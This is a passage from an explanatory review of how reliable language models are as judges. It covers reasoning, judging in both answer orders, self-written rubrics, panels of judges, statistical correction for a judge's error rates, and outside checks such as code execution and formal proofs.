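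Reasoning helps a judge more on some kinds of question than on others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 models on JudgeBench and two other benchmarks, and found the clearest gains in mathematics and coding. On knowledge and safety questions the gains were small, and sometimes the judge got worse because its reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens as judging without it, depending on the dataset. The researchers then trained a small program to decide which pairs of answers needed reasoning. On pairs like those in its training data, this matched the accuracy of reasoning about every pair with about half the computation.

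(Appending "Wait" can also make a model look at its own answer again, but it might make the model doubt a correct answer too.)

### Judging in both orders

Judging each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, addresses position bias but doubles the computation. It is more necessary when the answers are similar. In SAGE, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different strength, and on 25% when one model had written all six.

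Qian and colleagues report how often judges keep their verdict on JudgeBench and how often they are right in both orders. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the accuracy of the verdicts that survive:

| Judge | Ordinary accuracy | Verdicts that survive the swap | Accuracy of surviving verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.1% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 65.8% | 79.4% | 68.9% |
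| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 67.1% | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| Qian and colleagues' own 14B judge | 74.5% | 82.6% | 82.3% |

The verdicts that stay the same after the swap are three to eight points more accurate, but many are still wrong, because swapping the answers removes only the errors that depend on order. It also leaves a fifth to a third of the pairs undecided. Deciding those pairs by coin toss would bring Llama's accuracy back to 62.5%, about where it started. The second run is therefore useful only if the undecided pairs go to a better judge or a person.

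### Rubrics written by the judge

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. In the version that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline, the judge reads only the question and writes four to seven points that it can check separately. It then compares the two answers against that list. This adds one step per question and should stop the judge from changing its standards to suit the answers.

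Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for all 15 pairs of answers. This reduced inconsistency between the two orders of presenting the answers by 16.1% and contradictions in the ranking by 11.0%. But more consistent verdicts need not be more accurate. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, found that sharing only the structure of a rubric restored 62% of the total agreement between judges, so judges can agree because their rubrics have the same structure.

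Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested rubrics against human preferences on 1,147 pairs. They deliberately chose difficult cases, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges scored below 50%:

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
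| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Apart from DeepSeek, these judges gained only two to three points from their own rubrics. Some of that gain may come from reasoning, because the judges without a rubric had to answer immediately. The human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. Human rubrics and human preferences probably share some ideas about what makes a good answer, so this gap might be smaller when judging only correctness.

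In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate, but the model's rubric omits this and checks the arithmetic. The judge using the model's rubric therefore accepts an answer that assumes 3% and rejects one that asks for the rate.

Writing more rubrics didn't solve this, probably because a judge that doesn't know what matters in a question won't find out by writing a longer list. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. *Rubricon* (2026), a later method that refines its rubrics in two rounds, beat the next-best method on RubricBench by only half a point.

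A good rubric helps only if the judge applies it. In one case, a judge given a human-written rubric noted that an answer failed a mandatory requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

### Panels of judges

A panel takes a majority vote among several models so that their individual errors can cancel out, which works well if the errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, each model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In another, AlphaNLI, each model chooses the more plausible of two explanations.

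| Test | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel fell short because its members made the same mistakes. Kohli measures this with a formula from survey statistics,

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

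where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never give more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for a chain of thought on MNLI raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

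The correct labels in the first three tests are the majority opinions of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" could be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the nine judges also provided only as much information as two independent votes on RewardBench, which has fixed labels.

A panel can still make sense when nobody knows which judge is best, since finding out requires labelled answers. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%. Agreement among the judges also helps identify the more reliable verdicts, as the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine agreed, but on only 63.1% of the rest. If the judges' errors had been independent, however, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

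Other results are similarly modest. Feng and colleagues' panels were 2–15% more consistent than their best members. Debates, in which several copies of one model discuss the answers, mostly made verdicts less consistent. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a three-judge majority agreed with experts 69.2% of the time, while the best single judge agreed with them 75.3% of the time. With 100 samples, that difference could be due to chance.

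If judges share a known weakness, a voting rule other than a simple majority can help. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting anything that at least four judges had marked invalid raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. No voting rule could catch everything, because at least a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges.

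### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers is correct, and has a judge with known error rates. Let a be the true share of correct answers, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f its false positive rate. The judge will report a share

p = at + (1 − a)f.

Solving for a gives the corrected figure:

a = (p − f) / (t − f).

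If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 30% of wrong ones and 66% of all answers, the corrected estimate of the share that are correct is (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. For example, if 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 540 of those and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, for a total of 660, or 66%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula, which comes from medical screening, to language models. It shows that the raw figure can be too high or too low. This judge would overstate any accuracy below 75% and understate any accuracy above it. A model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be right 84% of the time, so its 30-point lead over the first model would appear to be 18 points.

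The correction fixes only the average. In the example, it shows that about 120 of the 660 accepted answers are wrong but not which ones, so it doesn't help someone who has a single verdict on two answers.

It also needs answers that people have already marked, because t and f are otherwise unknown. With n judged answers, m₁ labelled correct answers and m₀ labelled wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

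√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + a²t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f).

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind, the 60% estimate in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes roughly 560 labels and a very large number of judged answers, because with only 1,000 judged answers the margin would be 4.9 points even if the judge's error rates were known exactly.

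Using the human labels directly can be better than using them to correct a judge's results. If people marked a random 200 of the model's answers, the margin of error would be about 7 points. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge that is equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones must do both at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat direct labelling. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on human votes from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

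The correction is more useful when a developer can reuse old labels for new models. It still works if the new model has a different accuracy, but the judge's error rates must stay the same, and they often don't. Lu and colleagues found that judges' false positive rates depend on which model wrote the answers. Suppose the new model's mistakes are harder to spot, so that f rises from 30% to 45%. If the model's accuracy is 60%, the judge would mark 72% of its answers correct, and the formula would lower this only to 70%. In a poster on the method, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, which reduces this problem but requires more labels.

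### Calibrating many judges together

Jain and colleagues applied the same idea to all 14 of their judges at once. Each model had also written feedback on the 366 programs, which gave them 14 × 14 = 196 acceptance rates, one for each pairing of judge and writer. They assumed every rate follows the equation for p above and searched for the best-fitting values of the 42 unknowns: the share of each model's feedback that was valid, and each model's two error rates as a judge.

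Without any labels, this method was off by up to 15.8 points, because the verdicts look the same whether all the judges are too lenient or all the writers are very good. Labels for one writer's feedback made it about as accurate as the four-vote rule, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With labels for five writers, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

That is very accurate, but the test was fairly easy. Four of the six labelled writers had between 92.8% and 93.5% valid feedback, so predicting each writer's rate as the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The method also needs a lot of labelling. The researchers spent about 200 hours labelling five datasets, and each one contains roughly 900 to 1,200 pieces of feedback.

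### Checks that replace the judge

For some questions, running a program or consulting a source can replace the model's judgement. Jain and colleagues describe grading as simple for multiple-choice questions and for code that comes with tests, in contrast to open-ended tasks, which have many valid answers. Each kind of outside check removes a particular source of error, but still depends on someone choosing the right thing to check.

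Running a program shows what it does, regardless of the judge's opinion. A failed test is strong evidence of a fault if the test is right, but a passed test is weaker evidence that the program is correct. For example, a program might look for the largest number in a list by starting with 0 and replacing it with any larger number it meets. It will pass every test with positive numbers, but it will return 0 for a list containing only −3 and −1.

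Doing the calculation with code or a calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes. A few lines of code would have correctly counted the 19 integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10, which GPT-4 miscounted while judging. But a calculator would have given the same wrong answer to JudgeBench's noisy-channel question, because the mistake was in reading the problem.

A judge can look up facts in a source that it can't work out by reasoning, such as who won an award. The source then serves as a reference answer and carries the same risks.

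A machine-checked proof gives the most certainty. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the earlier ones, so a persuasive style can't influence the result. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, since a valid proof of a different statement doesn't answer that question.

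These checks can't show whether an explanation will help a student, whether a summary leaves out something important, or which of two pieces of advice is wiser. They also can't supply necessary information missing from a question. In the savings example, the sum would pass a calculator check even though the 3% was invented. Many answers contain some claims that can be checked this way and some that can't, so a judge may still have to assess the others.

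### A procedure for two conflicting answers

1. Find a claim on which the answers differ and check it without a model if possible. The rule-based checker that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted no wrong answers, while the language model accepted many.
2. If no such check exists, look for a reference answer that a competent person has confirmed. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, such references restored most of the accuracy that judges lost on questions they had failed.
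3. Choose a judge that wrote neither answer, preferably from another model family, and remove any statement of authorship. In *PROVE*, all four models were worst at checking their own answers, and Chae and colleagues changed judges' scores just by changing the label.
4. Let the judge reason first if the question involves mathematics, code or logic, where Jayarao and colleagues found the largest gains. Allow it to answer that both are wrong, as both totals were in Zheng and colleagues' example of the $280 book order.
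5. Repeat the comparison with the answers swapped, and treat a changed verdict as no verdict. In Shaik and colleagues' tests, the first verdict on such pairs was right only about half the time.
6. If the verdict survives, ask a second judge. Disagreement is a good reason to pass the question to a person who can work out the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since even Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts.
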